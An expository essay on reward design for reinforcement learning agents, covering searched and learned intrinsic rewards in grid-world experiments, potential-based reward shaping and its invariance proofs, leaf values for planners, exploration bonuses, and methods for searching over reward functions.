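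As with relieving thirst, keeping the boxes open more often was not always better. Some candidate rewards led agents to keep both boxes open even more often than the best reward did, but Singh and colleagues found that these agents did worse because they didn't take the time to eat after opening a box. Eating uses up a step, and an agent with a strong enough reward for open boxes can spend that step moving toward the next box.

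### When the best reward punishes what the designer wants

In Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes, the best rewards found by search still give the highest value to eating, which is what the designer scores. But the Fish-or-Bait experiment in Sorg's thesis produced rewards that penalise the outcome the designer values most.

The board is again 6 by 6, with walls. One corner has an endless supply of worms and another an endless supply of fish. The agent can move, pick up a worm or eat, and it can carry one worm at a time. To eat a fish, it must arrive at the fish corner with a worm as bait. If it eats on the way, it eats the bait. The designer's reward is 0.04 for a worm and 1.0 for a fish, so one fish is worth 25 worms.

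Eating worms is easy to learn, because the agent only has to find the corner and stay there. Fishing takes a long sequence of correct actions, and the agent, another Q-learner, acted at random on one step in ten. It needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. Sorg ran separate searches for lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps, at intervals of 1,000. Each candidate reward consisted of three numbers between −1 and 1: one for the step after a worm, one for the step after a fish and one for all other steps. The best rewards changed with the length of life:

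- For lifetimes up to about 12,000 steps, the best reward paid a little for worms and nothing for fish. The agent had no time to learn to fish anyway.
- Between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it paid a lot for worms and imposed a heavy penalty for eating fish.
- From 26,000 steps upwards, it paid a lot for fish and imposed a heavy penalty for eating worms.

In the middle range, the agent has enough time to learn to fish but too little left to benefit from it, and the penalty keeps it from starting. Rough arithmetic shows why the change comes so late. An agent that eats a worm at every step for 26,000 steps earns at most 1,040 points. One that starts fishing at step 12,000 has 14,000 steps to match that, so it needs a fish about every 13 or 14 steps.

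When the agent has a long life, the best reward ranks fish above worms again, as the designer does. The designer still prefers the agent eating a worm to eating nothing, but the best reward heavily penalizes eating one. Sorg's explanation is that an agent rewarded even slightly for eating worms will tend to eat its bait while it is learning, and then it can't catch the fish.

Sorg compared these rewards with a version of the designer's reward in which all three values were shifted by the constant that worked best, so better initial exploration alone can't explain the gain. The chosen reward did better at every lifetime, but only slightly up to 25,000 steps. Its agents switched to fishing once lifetimes reached 26,000 steps, while agents with the designer's reward did so only once lifetimes reached 40,000. Beyond that point, the advantage stayed at about 450 points.

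At lifetimes of about 40,000 steps, the best shift changed the reward for eating a worm from slightly positive to slightly negative. This doesn't change which behaviour is best in the long run, but the agent's table starts at zero, so a negative reward for the first worm makes the agent less likely to keep eating them. Sorg also varied how often the agent acted at random. The more often it did, the longer its life had to be before the best reward favoured fish, because random actions make it harder to carry a worm across the board without eating it.

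None of the candidate reward functions could reward carrying a worm, the most obvious intermediate step in this world, because they depended only on what the agent had eaten and how recently. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a reward for carrying bait would have done better. But an agent rewarded at every step for holding a worm might never give it up to catch a fish.

### Steps, exploration and distractions

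The clearest examples of rewarding a step on the way to the goal are the rewards for relief from thirst and for the half-open box. The reward for height in Acrobot is similar. So is the one Metoyer's search selected, which gives the agent a reward the first time in each episode that it picks something up, puts something down, or works a door or box.

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, found the same thing with a far more flexible kind of reward. They trained a neural network to compute the agent's reward from the whole record of its life so far. In one of their worlds, the agent must collect a key before opening any of three boxes. The designer's reward for the key is 0, and agents that learned from that reward never learned to open a box. Agents that used the learned reward, which reflected the need for the key, explored almost as well as a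 near-optimal strategy written by hand.

*Rewards for exploration* include the recency bonus and, less obviously, the shifted versions of the designer's reward. Zheng and colleagues' networks learned to reward exploration only while it was useful. In a set of empty rooms with one hidden goal, the learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to keep returning to it. A standard bonus for rarely visited states kept encouraging exploration after the agent had found the goal, which hindered it. Sorg also derived an exploration reward mathematically rather than by search. This reward is proportional to the remaining uncertainty in the agent's model of the world, and it comes with a proof that the agent explores efficiently.

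Rewarding useful steps and rewarding exploration can overlap. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) uses Hungry-Thirsty as its example of an exploration problem, because the agent gets no reward from the designer until it discovers that it must drink before it can eat. Rewarding the agent for relieving its thirst encourages a useful step and also solves that exploration problem.

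*Punishment* serves several purposes. In Fish-or-Bait, it keeps the agent away from a distraction, either the worms or the fish, depending on how long the agent will live. Sorg also found that an agent whose model rests on poor assumptions can score higher if its reward punishes it for visiting the regions it models badly. The agent makes poor decisions in those regions, even if nothing there is bad in itself, and keeping it out is easier than improving its model.

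In another world, Zheng and colleagues swapped the values of two objects every 250 episodes, so that the best object became the worst. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward turned negative for the behaviour that was still earning the most reward from the designer. This made the agent less committed to that behaviour, and it adapted faster after the swap. As with the penalty on fish, the best reward briefly punishes something that the designer still rewards.

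### Do the best rewards value intermediate states?

The best rewards in Hungry-Thirsty, Boxes and the world with the key can fairly be described as giving value to intermediate states. That description doesn't fit Fish-or-Bait, where the best rewards only changed the reward for events that the designer already scored. It also fits the recency bonus poorly, since that bonus gives no lasting value to any square or action.

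The experimenters also strongly influenced the answer, because a search can only find rewards that its candidates can express. Singh and colleagues let the reward depend on the state of the boxes so that it could encourage "playing with" them. In Hungry-Thirsty, the candidates could depend only on hunger and thirst, so any departure from the designer's goal had to involve thirst. The key is stronger evidence, because Zheng and colleagues gave their network the agent's full history, and the network had to learn that the key mattered.

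When the best reward functions reward an intermediate state, they usually give less for it than for the goal itself. In Hungry-Thirsty, a step without thirst is worth 0.04 to a hungry agent, while a meal brings a reward of 0.5 or 1.0. In Boxes, the reward is at most 0.2 for opening a box and at least 0.3 for eating. The forgetful bird's reward is an exception, because it weights recency far more heavily than eating.

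The best reward for a state, and even whether it is positive or negative, depends on the agent as much as on the world. In Fish-or-Bait, every search used the same board, learning rule and designer's values for worms and fish. Lengthening the agent's life from 25,000 steps to 26,000 changed the best reward found for eating fish from a heavy penalty to a large positive reward.

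## Why are steps common to many environments rewarded while local details are left to learning?

To eat in Boxes, the agent has to walk to a corner that holds a box and then open the box. The best reward function rewards opening the box but leaves the agent to learn the walk. Singh and colleagues hypothesize that the best reward function reflects regularities across all the environments the agent may face, including how those environments interact with the agent's make-up. They also hypothesize that the value function, which the agent learns afresh in each lifetime, reflects the regularities of its particular environment. On every board, food comes from a box the agent has just opened, so the reward function can reward opening. The corners that hold the boxes differ from board to board but stay the same throughout the agent's lifetime, so it has time to learn them.

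### Six boards and one reward

The explanation rests on the order of events. The designer settles the reward before chance picks the board, so the same payments apply on every board. The expected score is an average:

J(R) = Σ P(M) J_M(R)

where J_M(R) is the mean score on board M of agents with reward R. A payment for some feature may raise the score on one board and lower it on another. It survives the search only if it helps on average.

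Two boxes can occupy four corners in six ways, and three of these arrangements put a box in the north-west corner. The meal figures that follow are invented. Suppose that rewarding the agent for standing in that corner brings it 20 extra meals per lifetime in those three arrangements, because it finds a box sooner. In the other three, it wastes time in an empty corner and misses 30 meals. The average effect is (3 × 20 − 3 × 30)/6, a loss of 5 meals. If rewarding the agent for opening a box brings 20 extra meals in every arrangement, the average gain is 20.

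If the agent lost only 10 meals when the corner was empty, the corner reward could be worth keeping, because it would gain the agent 5 meals on average despite being misleading on half the boards. Rewarding all four corners equally might do better still. Boxes stand only in corners, so a small reward for corners would draw a new agent away from the other 32 squares on every board, and the agent would only have to learn which two corners to visit.

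The Boxes experiment could not test any of this, because its candidate rewards ignored the agent's location. Singh and colleagues regard their experiments as clearly demonstrating the division between reward and learning, but they built part of that division into the design of Boxes.

Niekum's work on Hungry-Thirsty is a fairer test. Letting the reward depend on the agent's position produced only a small gain, as the hypothesis would predict, since food and water occupied random corners. Even that gain may have come from something true of all 12 layouts, such as food and water always being in corners. Niekum also gave the search two or four extra variables containing only random numbers. These slowed progress relatively little, and the search apparently learned to ignore them. Since those variables were present in every environment, a feature has to be useful as well as common for the search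 to include it in the reward.

### Boxes that never move and boxes that are sometimes empty

If the boxes stood in the same two corners in every lifetime, there would be one board instead of six. Rewarding the agent for reaching the north-west corner would then be either always right or always wrong. If it were right, rewarding the squares on the way there would be right too, and a search with enough freedom could encode the whole route in the reward function, leaving the agent little to learn. Whether a corner counts as a local detail therefore depends on the distribution of environments.

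Now let the boxes move again, but put food in them on only a fraction p of the boards. On the rest, food grows on bushes, and opening boxes wastes time. Say that a payment for opening gains g meals where the boxes hold food and loses c meals where they do not. It raises the expected score if

p × g > (1 − p) × c, which means p > c / (g + c)

With a gain of 30 meals and a loss of 10, the threshold is a quarter, so rewarding the agent for opening a box could still help even if doing so leads to nothing on most boards. If the other boards had no food at all, the loss c would be zero, because every agent scores nothing there, and the reward would help however rare the boards with food were. Being useful in many environments adds to a step's average gain, but a rarely useful step can also be worth rewarding if it helps a lot when it works and does little harm when it doesn't.

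The best reward for opening boxes would probably also shrink as boxes become less reliable. An agent with a small reward for opening boxes will drop the habit once it learns that the bushes bring more reward, while a large one could keep it at the boxes for life. If boxes with food had red lids, a reward for opening red boxes would never mislead the agent, and it could ignore the others.

### Features that travel with the agent

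An agent's surroundings change from one lifetime to the next, but its own workings may stay the same. Singh and colleagues therefore divide the environment into external and internal parts. For an animal, the internal part includes its muscles and hunger, which its decision-making part has to deal with just as it does the weather. These stay much the same across individuals and generations, so a reward that depends on them can apply in every external environment.

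An agent can compute the recency bonus, for example, in any world, as long as it records when it last took each action in each state. In the forgetful bird's world, a reward for reaching the end of one particular corridor would help much less consistently, because only about one worm in three appears there. The worm's location differs between environments, and within each one it changes after every meal, too often for the bird's value function to track it reliably. A reward for touring the corridors helps with any sequence of worm locations, and the bird plans the individual moves.

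Singh and colleagues use this to explain why the standard examples of intrinsic motivation, such as curiosity and surprise, so often depend on something inside the agent. They do not define intrinsic motivation by that dependence, since hunger is internal too. They also cite earlier work by Konidaris and Barto on transfer between tasks, which separates features tied to the agent from features tied to the problem.

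Other researchers design such rewards by hand. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports some progress towards universal rewards, which apply across environments and use only what an agent observes during its lifetime, but notes that the existing ones fail in characteristic ways. A feature that an agent can compute everywhere is not necessarily worth rewarding everywhere. In the empty rooms, for example, the agent could still compute the standard bonus for rarely visited states after it had found the goal, but by then the bonus was a hindrance.

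### A reward learned over many lifetimes

Zheng and colleagues ran the main later test of the hypothesis. Each of their agents started its lifetime with a random policy and a task drawn from a distribution. A lifetime had many episodes, or separate attempts, and the agent kept learning from one to the next. As in the earlier experiments, only the reward function carried over between lifetimes. The experimenters adjusted it by a gradient method to raise the *lifetime return*, the discounted total of the designer's reward over all episodes in a lifetime. The neural network that computed the reward could use earlier episodes as well as the current one.

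They used four families of tasks, all on small grids.

| World | What the agent has to find out | What holds in every lifetime | What the learned reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | Where the invisible goal is | There is one goal, and it never moves | Visiting new places, then returning to the goal |
| Random ABC | Whether object A or C is worth more | B is never worth more than C | Trying A and C, then keeping to the better one |
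| Key-Box | Which of three boxes is worth most | No box opens without the key | Fetching the key and trying out the boxes |
| Non-stationary ABC | Whether A or C is better at present | A and C swap values every 250 episodes | Keeping to the better object until shortly before a swap |

Random ABC shows most clearly how the learned reward differs from a fixed reward for each object. At the start of each lifetime, the experimenters drew a value for A between −1 and 1, for B between −0.5 and 0, and for C between 0 and 0.5. These values stayed the same for 50 episodes, each of which ended when the agent reached an object or ran out of time. B is never worth more than C, so penalising B is right in every lifetime, and the learned reward penalised it throughout.

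The choice between A and C is harder. A is worth 0 on average and C 0.25, so a designer who had to favour one object in all lifetimes would choose C. But A is better in 37.5 per cent of lifetimes, and an agent that always took the better of the two would average about 0.40 per episode. Ignoring the time the agent needs to learn its way around, trying each object once and then keeping to the better one would earn about 19 points over 50 episodes, against 12.5 for always choosing C. Agents with the learned reward came close to a handwritten strategy of this kind. In one lifetime that Zheng and colleagues plotted, A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1. The reward favoured A in the first episode, whichever of the two the agent had not yet tried in the second, and A from then on.

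In Key-Box, the positions of the agent, the key and the boxes changed every episode, giving more than three billion possible states. Rewarding a particular square would therefore have been useless even within a single lifetime. The agent always needed the key, and the learned reward reflected this. Key-Box fits the hypothesis better than Boxes does, because the experimenters let the network base its rewards on positions as well as objects.

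Agents did much worse when the network received only the current time step instead of the history, because it then had no record of which objects or places the agent had already tried. Agents also did worse, in every world except Empty Rooms, when the experimenters trained the reward to raise the return of single episodes instead of whole lifetimes. Trying A may end an episode with a negative score, so training on single-episode return penalizes the attempt even if the agent uses the result for the rest of its life.

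These results also complicate the hypothesis. Once an agent in Random ABC has tried both objects, the learned reward encourages A in some lifetimes and C in others, so it does reflect a local detail. The network maps histories to rewards in the same way in every lifetime, but the rewards adapt to each lifetime because they depend on the agent's history. The agent still has to learn how to reach the object.

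### Passing on a reward or a policy

A policy could also pass on what agents have in common across lifetimes. Zheng and colleagues compared their reward with two methods that take this approach, MAML and RL². MAML trains a starting policy that adapts to a new task after a few updates. RL² trains a policy whose memory spans the whole lifetime, so it adapts based on what has already happened.

RL² did better than the learned reward. Agents trained by RL² or MAML performed well from the start because they already knew how to move around the grid. Agents with the learned reward began with random behaviour, but eventually overtook MAML and came close to RL².

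The ranking of the methods changed when the experimenters altered the agent. In Random ABC, they swapped the effects of left and right and of up and down. The policies from MAML and RL² then did poorly, because they had learned which actions to take. New agents trained with the learned reward still did well, because that reward depended on what happened in the world, not on which action caused it. The same reward helped agents with four extra diagonal moves, to which the old policies could not be applied. It also helped agents that used Q-learning, although the experimenters had developed it with a different algorithm, actor-critic.

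Zheng and colleagues describe the difference as one between knowing "what" to do and knowing "how" to do it. An agent with a new body has to relearn how to reach an object, but it may still benefit from a reward for the same object. However, all the new agents in the test started from scratch, so they shared the old agents' most important weakness. In Fish-or-Bait, the best reward can change sign only because the agent lives longer, so success with new moves and a new algorithm does not mean that the reward would suit a much more capable agent.

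The comparison with RL² also shows that the argument from recurrence explains which knowledge is worth passing on, but not why that knowledge should take the form of a goal. In both Singh's and Zheng's experiments, only the reward could improve from one lifetime to the next, so any useful regularity had to end up in the reward.

Other researchers have captured what environments share in other ways. Oh and colleagues, in work that Metoyer reviews, searched for a learning rule in toy worlds and found one that also worked on Atari video games. Snel and Whiteson's *Learning Potential Functions and their Representations for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* uses potential-based shaping, a form of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged, to capture what stays the same across tasks.

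### Does recurrence cause the reward?

There seems to be no experiment that varies how often a step is useful across environments and measures how much reward the search assigns to it. An experimenter could put food in the boxes on a tenth of the boards, then a fifth, and so on, with food elsewhere on the rest, and repeat the reward search each time. For now, the claim that steps are rewarded because they are common rests on examples, most of them from worlds that researchers built to illustrate it. The four families in Zheng's experiments can't isolate this effect because they differ in too many other ways.

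In Boxes, the bonus for a half-open box was at least 0.11 when boxes held food for the agent's whole life, but only 0.04 when they held food in the second half alone. This fits the expectation that a less reliable step should be rewarded less. The comparison is only suggestive, however, because the second group of agents also lived twice as long, the grid of candidate values was coarse, and the reliability of the boxes varied over time rather than between boards.

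Metoyer's search scored each candidate reward function on two tasks, both of which require the agent to pick up a key and open a door. Only one also requires it to put the key down, because it has to pick up a box behind the door and can carry only one thing at a time. Among 120 candidates drawn at random, those that rewarded picking things up and operating doors or boxes tended to score higher, while those that rewarded dropping things tended to score lower. The two steps common to both tasks were thus the ones worth rewarding. But Metoyer made this comparison after seeing the results, and with only two tasks, rewarding dropping may have lowered scores for some other reason. For example, an agent that drops the key too early has to go back for it.

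Recent work on evolving rewards does not always use a distribution of environments. In *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), language models write and revise reward programs, but the rules of the world stay the same throughout each run. The search keeps a reward if the agent trained on it outperforms the others as measured by that same reward, so it does not select for rewards that work in different worlds.

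Metoyer's test on a third task, which was not used in the search, shows that a general reward can work less well than one tailored to the task. The agent has to find a key in one room to reach an object locked in another. The reward found by the search, which an agent earns for picking up any object and working any door, beat the plain task reward, but only 4 of 20 agents learned to solve the task reliably. With a handmade reward for exploring, picking up keys and opening the locked door, but not for other pickups or doors, all 20 did. The two rewards also differed in other ways, including how often an agent could earn them again. On one of the tasks used in the search, where the handmade reward also covered any pickup and any door, the reward found by the search did better.

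## Can a limited agent be helped without changing what it wants?

The rewards found by search help a limited agent by giving it new ends, such as relief from thirst, which it keeps even if they stop serving the designer. A more cautious designer might want extra reward that speeds up learning without changing the best behaviour. Adding reward to guide an agent is called reward shaping. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a form of it that never changes which policy is best.

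### A payment that invites a loop

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is in state N. One step away is state M, and one step beyond M is the goal, which is worth 1 and ends the task. To draw the agent towards the goal, the designer pays it b each time it enters M. From N, the agent can do one of two things:

- If it goes on to the goal, it collects b now and 1 a step later, for a total of b + 0.9.
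- If it steps back to N and returns, it enters M every two steps. It collects b + 0.81b + 0.81²b + …, which comes to b/(1 − 0.81), or b/0.19.

With b = 0.1, continuing is worth 1.0 and looping about 0.53. With b = 0.3, continuing is worth 1.2 and looping about 1.58. Looping is worth more once b exceeds about 0.21, so a reward of roughly a fifth of the goal's value is enough to keep a competent agent from ever finishing.

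In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

The remedy is to charge the agent for leaving M as well as paying it for arriving. *Potential-based shaping* gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′

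F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let M have potential b and every other state a potential of 0. Entering M from N now adds 0.9b to the reward. Leaving M subtracts b one step later, which is discounted to 0.9b when measured from N, so the loop nets zero for any b. Going on to the goal is worth 0.9b + 0.9(1 − b) = 0.9, the same as without shaping.

### Why the best policy stays the same

The same cancellation happens along any path. Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards are

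[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potentials are bounded, the final term shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, which matters because limited agents rarely find the best policy.

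Potentials need care in tasks that end. Suppose M also borders a pit that ends the task and has no reward of its own, and the designer gives the pit a potential of 2. Falling in then gives the agent a reward of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, more than the goal does, and the task ends before later steps can subtract any of that bonus. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the usual precaution of setting the potential of every final state to zero.

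Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. For a particular task, other changes can also leave the best policy unchanged, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all of them.

### A head start that wears off

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed what this kind of shaping does to a Q-learning agent. Take two agents with the same learning rate. The first receives shaping rewards and starts with a table of zeros. The second receives no shaping, but each of its entries Q(s, a) starts at Φ(s). Give both the same experiences. If the first agent's entries are lower than the second's by Φ(s) before an update, the first agent moves its entry towards

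r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[max Q₂(s′, b) − Φ(s′)] = r + γ max Q₂(s′, b) − Φ(s)

where Q₂ is the second agent's table. This is the second agent's own target minus Φ(s), so the gap between the tables never changes. The gap is also the same for every action in a state. Both agents therefore rank the actions identically, and they behave alike under any rule that looks only at differences between entries, as most do.

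Potential-based shaping gives the agent a first guess at its value function. The ideal guess is the true value of each state under the best policy, because the agent then only has to look one step ahead. The agent gradually corrects these guesses with experience, so both the help and any bias fade as it learns.

A bad guess can still make learning much slower. Wiewiora warns that if the initial values are too low, the agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions just to find the goal once. In a deterministic world, that time is only polynomial if the initial values are too high.

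This equivalence also helps explain the earlier experiments. A potential of 1 in every state, with γ = 0.99, adds 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 at every step, a small constant like those that made the Q-learning agents explore. Singh and colleagues, and later Sorg, allowed such constants when they looked for the best version of the designer's reward, so their winning rewards also beat the simplest potential-based shaping. Neither comparison included potentials that vary from state to state, which might have done better.

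### Agents that a first guess cannot help

Sorg's main reply is that the guarantee doesn't account for the agent's limits. It ensures that the best policy stays best, which is little use to an agent that will never reach that policy. In Fish-or-Bait, many agents' lifetimes ended before their value estimates had settled.

Other agents would fall short however long they lived. One is the bird that could not see or remember where the worm was. It planned without a depth limit, so any potential would cancel out of its plans and leave its behaviour unchanged. Another is Sorg's agent, which scores higher when its reward includes a penalty for entering regions it models badly. Its shortest route passes through a dark room, but under the best reward found, it takes the long way round. A perfect agent would go through the room, so a reward that preserves the best policy must still favour that route.

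### Values at the end of a search tree

For a planner that looks only d steps ahead, the shaping rewards along each path add up to γᵈΦ(s_d) − Φ(s₀). The second term is the same for every path, so shaping in effect adds a bonus for the state where the search stops. Game programs have long used such bonuses, called *leaf values*. In the bird's planning formula, Q₀ = 0 means that the bird ignores any reward beyond the horizon. A leaf value replaces that zero with an estimate of the reward beyond it.

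Leaf values keep helping because the planner adds them every time it plans. If limited depth is the agent's only weakness and the leaf values equal the true values under the best policy, even a planner of depth 1 behaves perfectly, and no other reward can improve on it. For the bird that could see the worm, leaf values that rose as it got closer would have been enough without a taste for novelty, although somebody would have had to work them out.

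Planners usually have other weaknesses. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) showed that in many planners a reward function can reproduce the effect of any leaf value, but leaf values can't reproduce the effect of every reward function. A leaf value must treat two paths to the same state alike, while a reward can favour one of them, which is useful when the planner makes mistakes partway along the path.

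Sorg tested this on a marble maze, a 5-by-5 board with eight pits that send the agent back to the start. Each move has a one-in-five chance of going sideways. The planner's estimates were noisy because it sampled only two outcomes for each action instead of considering all of them. At every depth, freely chosen rewards did better than leaf values tuned by the same method, and brought the planner close to the best possible score. Even with the true values at the leaves, a planner of depth 3 did worse than one of depth 1, because the deeper search accumulated more sampling error.

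The maze test favors chosen rewards, however. Each combination of state, action and next state had its own reward, while the leaf values had only one number per state. The rewards could therefore encode the right move in every square, as the 324 rewards could in the corridors.

The comparison in Othello was fairer because both methods had the same 64 weights, one for each square of the board. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5. The planner sampled 100 possible futures before each move, and its opponent planned to the same depth with the designer's reward.

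| Planning depth | Chosen rewards compared with leaf values |
|---|---|
| 2 | No better |
| 16 | Better than every set of leaf values tried |
| 32 | No significant difference between the best of each |

Sorg also had players from different experiments play the same depth-2 opponent. The depth-16 player with chosen rewards scored about 0.94, and a depth-2 player with leaf values scored 0.88. The deeper search may account for part of that difference. Sorg suspects that at depth 32, 100 samples were too few for either method to work well. The results support using chosen rewards for planners with particular errors, but they don't show that leaf values are worse in general.

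### Bonuses that fade

Exploration bonuses are a compromise because they change what the agent pursues only while it still has something to learn. The simplest case is a choice between slot machines with unknown payouts. A method called UCB adds a bonus to each machine's estimated payout and shrinks that bonus as the agent plays the machine. The agent's total loss, compared with always playing the best machine, then grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays.

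Worlds with many states need a bonus for each action in each state. If n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, Strehl and Littman's bonus is β/√n and Kolter and Ng's is β/(n + 1), where β sets the size of the bonus. After 100 tries, the first bonus has fallen to a tenth of β and the second to about a hundredth.

Sorg's own bonus uses what the agent already believes. The agent assigns probabilities to the possible worlds it might be in, and plans as if their average were the real one. This keeps planning affordable, but the plan takes no account of what the agent would learn on the way. The bonus makes up for that:

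bonus(s, a) = β_R σ_R + β_T √(Σ σ_T²)

Here σ_R is the standard deviation, across the possible worlds, of the reward for taking action a in state s. Each σ_T is the same measure for the probability of one possible next state. When the agent has good reason to think two places are alike, exploring one can reduce the bonus for both.

Sorg chose the coefficients so that the agent's estimates are very probably too high. As a result, when an action looks good, either it is good or the agent learns something by taking it. Sorg proved that, with high probability, the agent acts almost optimally on all but a limited number of time steps, and that this number grows only polynomially with the difficulty of the problem.

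But the agent's life may end before it reaches that limited number. As Sorg notes, such proofs also assume that the agent has enough computing power to find the best plan for the reward it has. They cover agents that lack knowledge, but not agents that can't plan far enough ahead or whose models will never be right.

### Potentials that track what the agent has learned

Ordinary potentials depend on the agent's current state in the environment. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) let them depend on everything the agent has observed so far. They treat learning as one long decision problem, a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which the agent's knowledge is part of the state. A potential can then reward the agent for gaining information. The shaping reward becomes γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁), where hₜ is the history up to step t.

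One experiment has 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward, with γ = 0.9. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. After n levers, a new one earns 0.9(n + 1) − n = 0.9 − 0.1n in shaping reward, and a familiar one earns −0.1n, so a new lever always earns 0.9 more at that step. It also raises n, which lowers the shaping reward by 0.1 at every later step, a discounted total of 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9. An agent that could plan through its own learning would see that the bonus cancels out. The learner in the experiment did not plan that far ahead, so the bonus led it to try more levers. Once it had tried all 100, every lever earned the same −10 in shaping reward and only the real reward distinguished them, so the agent settled on the lever that gave it. With a bonus for varied behaviour instead, it kept switching between that lever and others.

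Lidayan and colleagues proved that when an outer process trains a learning agent over many tasks, this form of potential is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that the best way of learning stays the best. They also proved that for a single agent learning one task, a potential that never falls and has an upper limit eventually leaves at most a negligible error in the best policy.

They illustrated the first result with two slot machines that pay with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The agent gets ten plays and doesn't know which machine is which. An outer process trained it with extra reward based on how often it played the first machine that paid. Using this count as a potential sped up training, and the agent still learned the best strategy. Using it as a plain reward produced an agent that stuck with the first machine to pay, even when that was the bad one.

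Their Mountain Car experiment shows how much the choice of potential matters. A car in a valley must first back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. When they rewarded the car for its distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal and collect that reward instead. Using the same distance as an ordinary potential removed this incentive but didn't speed up learning, possibly because the car lost reward each time it rolled back. The car learned to reach the goal sooner with a potential based on the greatest distance reached so far, which doesn't fall when the car rolls back.

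Designers can also revise a potential during training. Bahrpeyma describes Devlin and Kudenko's condition that the shaping reward must use the old state's potential from when the agent left it and the new state's potential from when the agent reached it. Many modern agents store past steps and learn from them again later. If the program updates only the new state's potential in a stored reward, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee fails.

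### When can a means stay a means?

Potential-based shaping could probably have kept water as only a means to eating in Hungry-Thirsty. Suppose every state without thirst has a potential of 0.4. The agent then gains about 0.4 when it drinks, loses 0.004 at each step while it isn't thirsty, and loses 0.4 when thirst returns. If a devaluation test removed the food, every policy would be equally worthless, so a fully trained agent would have no reason to keep drinking. The 2009 search could not have found this solution because its candidates assigned rewards to states rather than to changes of state, so its result does not show that the agent needed relief from thirst as an end.

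One drawback of this safety is that the designer needs to know some of what the agent was supposed to learn, because a good potential approximates the value function. A potential based on thirst would suit all 12 boards, unlike one based on particular squares.

Help that doesn't change what the agent wants may also be weaker. Bahrpeyma notes that there is much more theory about when shaping is safe than about when it is useful. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that a simulated humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based rewards than with ordinary shaping, though the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to their scale. Bahrpeyma also reports that in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, some corrections that made exploration bonuses safe removed their advantage, while a later method kept it.

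These drawbacks are often worth accepting when the agent lacks knowledge that it will gain from experience, or when it has a short planning horizon that a good estimate of later reward can make up for. Permanent flaws need a different remedy. For example, an agent that will never learn to model the dark room correctly needs either a better model or a reward that keeps it out of the room.

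## How are good reward functions found?

Most designers look for rewards by hand. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92 per cent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89 per cent said their rewards were sub-optimal. Automatic searches differ mainly in how much information they get from each simulated lifetime. The simplest use only its score. Others also work out how each part of the reward affected the score, so they can work with far fewer lifetimes.

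### Trying every candidate

Singh and colleagues used exhaustive search, scoring every combination on a grid of reward values. This kind of search can't get stuck on a merely decent reward when the grid contains a better one. Having a score for every candidate also let them see that only a narrow range of thirst penalties helped.

Each number added to the reward multiplies the combinations to try. If each number can take ten values, a reward made of four numbers has 10,000 combinations and one made of seven has 10 million. The Boxes search had 54,000 candidates, and running each for a single lifetime of 10,000 steps takes 540 million steps. A table of 324 rewards, like the one Sorg used in the corridors, would have more than 10⁹⁷ combinations even with only two values per entry. No computer could try them all, so the designer has to limit the reward to a few numbers.

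### Breeding reward programs

Genetic programming searches a much larger space of reward functions by trying only a small part of it. It starts with a population of short programs that each compute a reward from the agent's state. It scores each program by running agent lifetimes with that program's rewards, then makes the next generation by altering and recombining the programs that scored best.

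Niekum evolved the Hungry-Thirsty rewards with PushGP, a system that can in principle express any computable function. The evolved rewards beat the best one found by exhaustive search because they could use values between the points of that search's grid. Adding the agent's position as an input made the space of programs much larger. The search with position therefore trailed the simpler search until about the tenth generation, then overtook it.

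Niekum and colleagues found larger gains in short lifetimes, which also take little compute to simulate. But genetic programming still needs whole lifetimes to score each program, and it discards nearly all the information from them. If an agent eats 400 times in a lifetime, the search records a score of 400 but not which rewards led the agent to the food.

### Following the slope

A gradient method uses more of this information. Let w be one adjustable number in the reward, u a number that sets the agent's policy, and J the designer's score. A small change in w changes u, and the change in u changes J. The chain rule multiplies the two effects:

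dJ/dw = (dJ/du) × (du/dw)

The first factor is how much the designer's score changes when the policy changes. Standard *policy-gradient* methods already estimate this from experience, by checking which actions tend to come before high scores. The second factor is how much the policy changes when the reward changes. To calculate it, the designer has to know how the agent turns rewards into behaviour. The search then adds a small multiple of dJ/dw to w and repeats. The same experience gives an estimated slope for every number in the reward at once.

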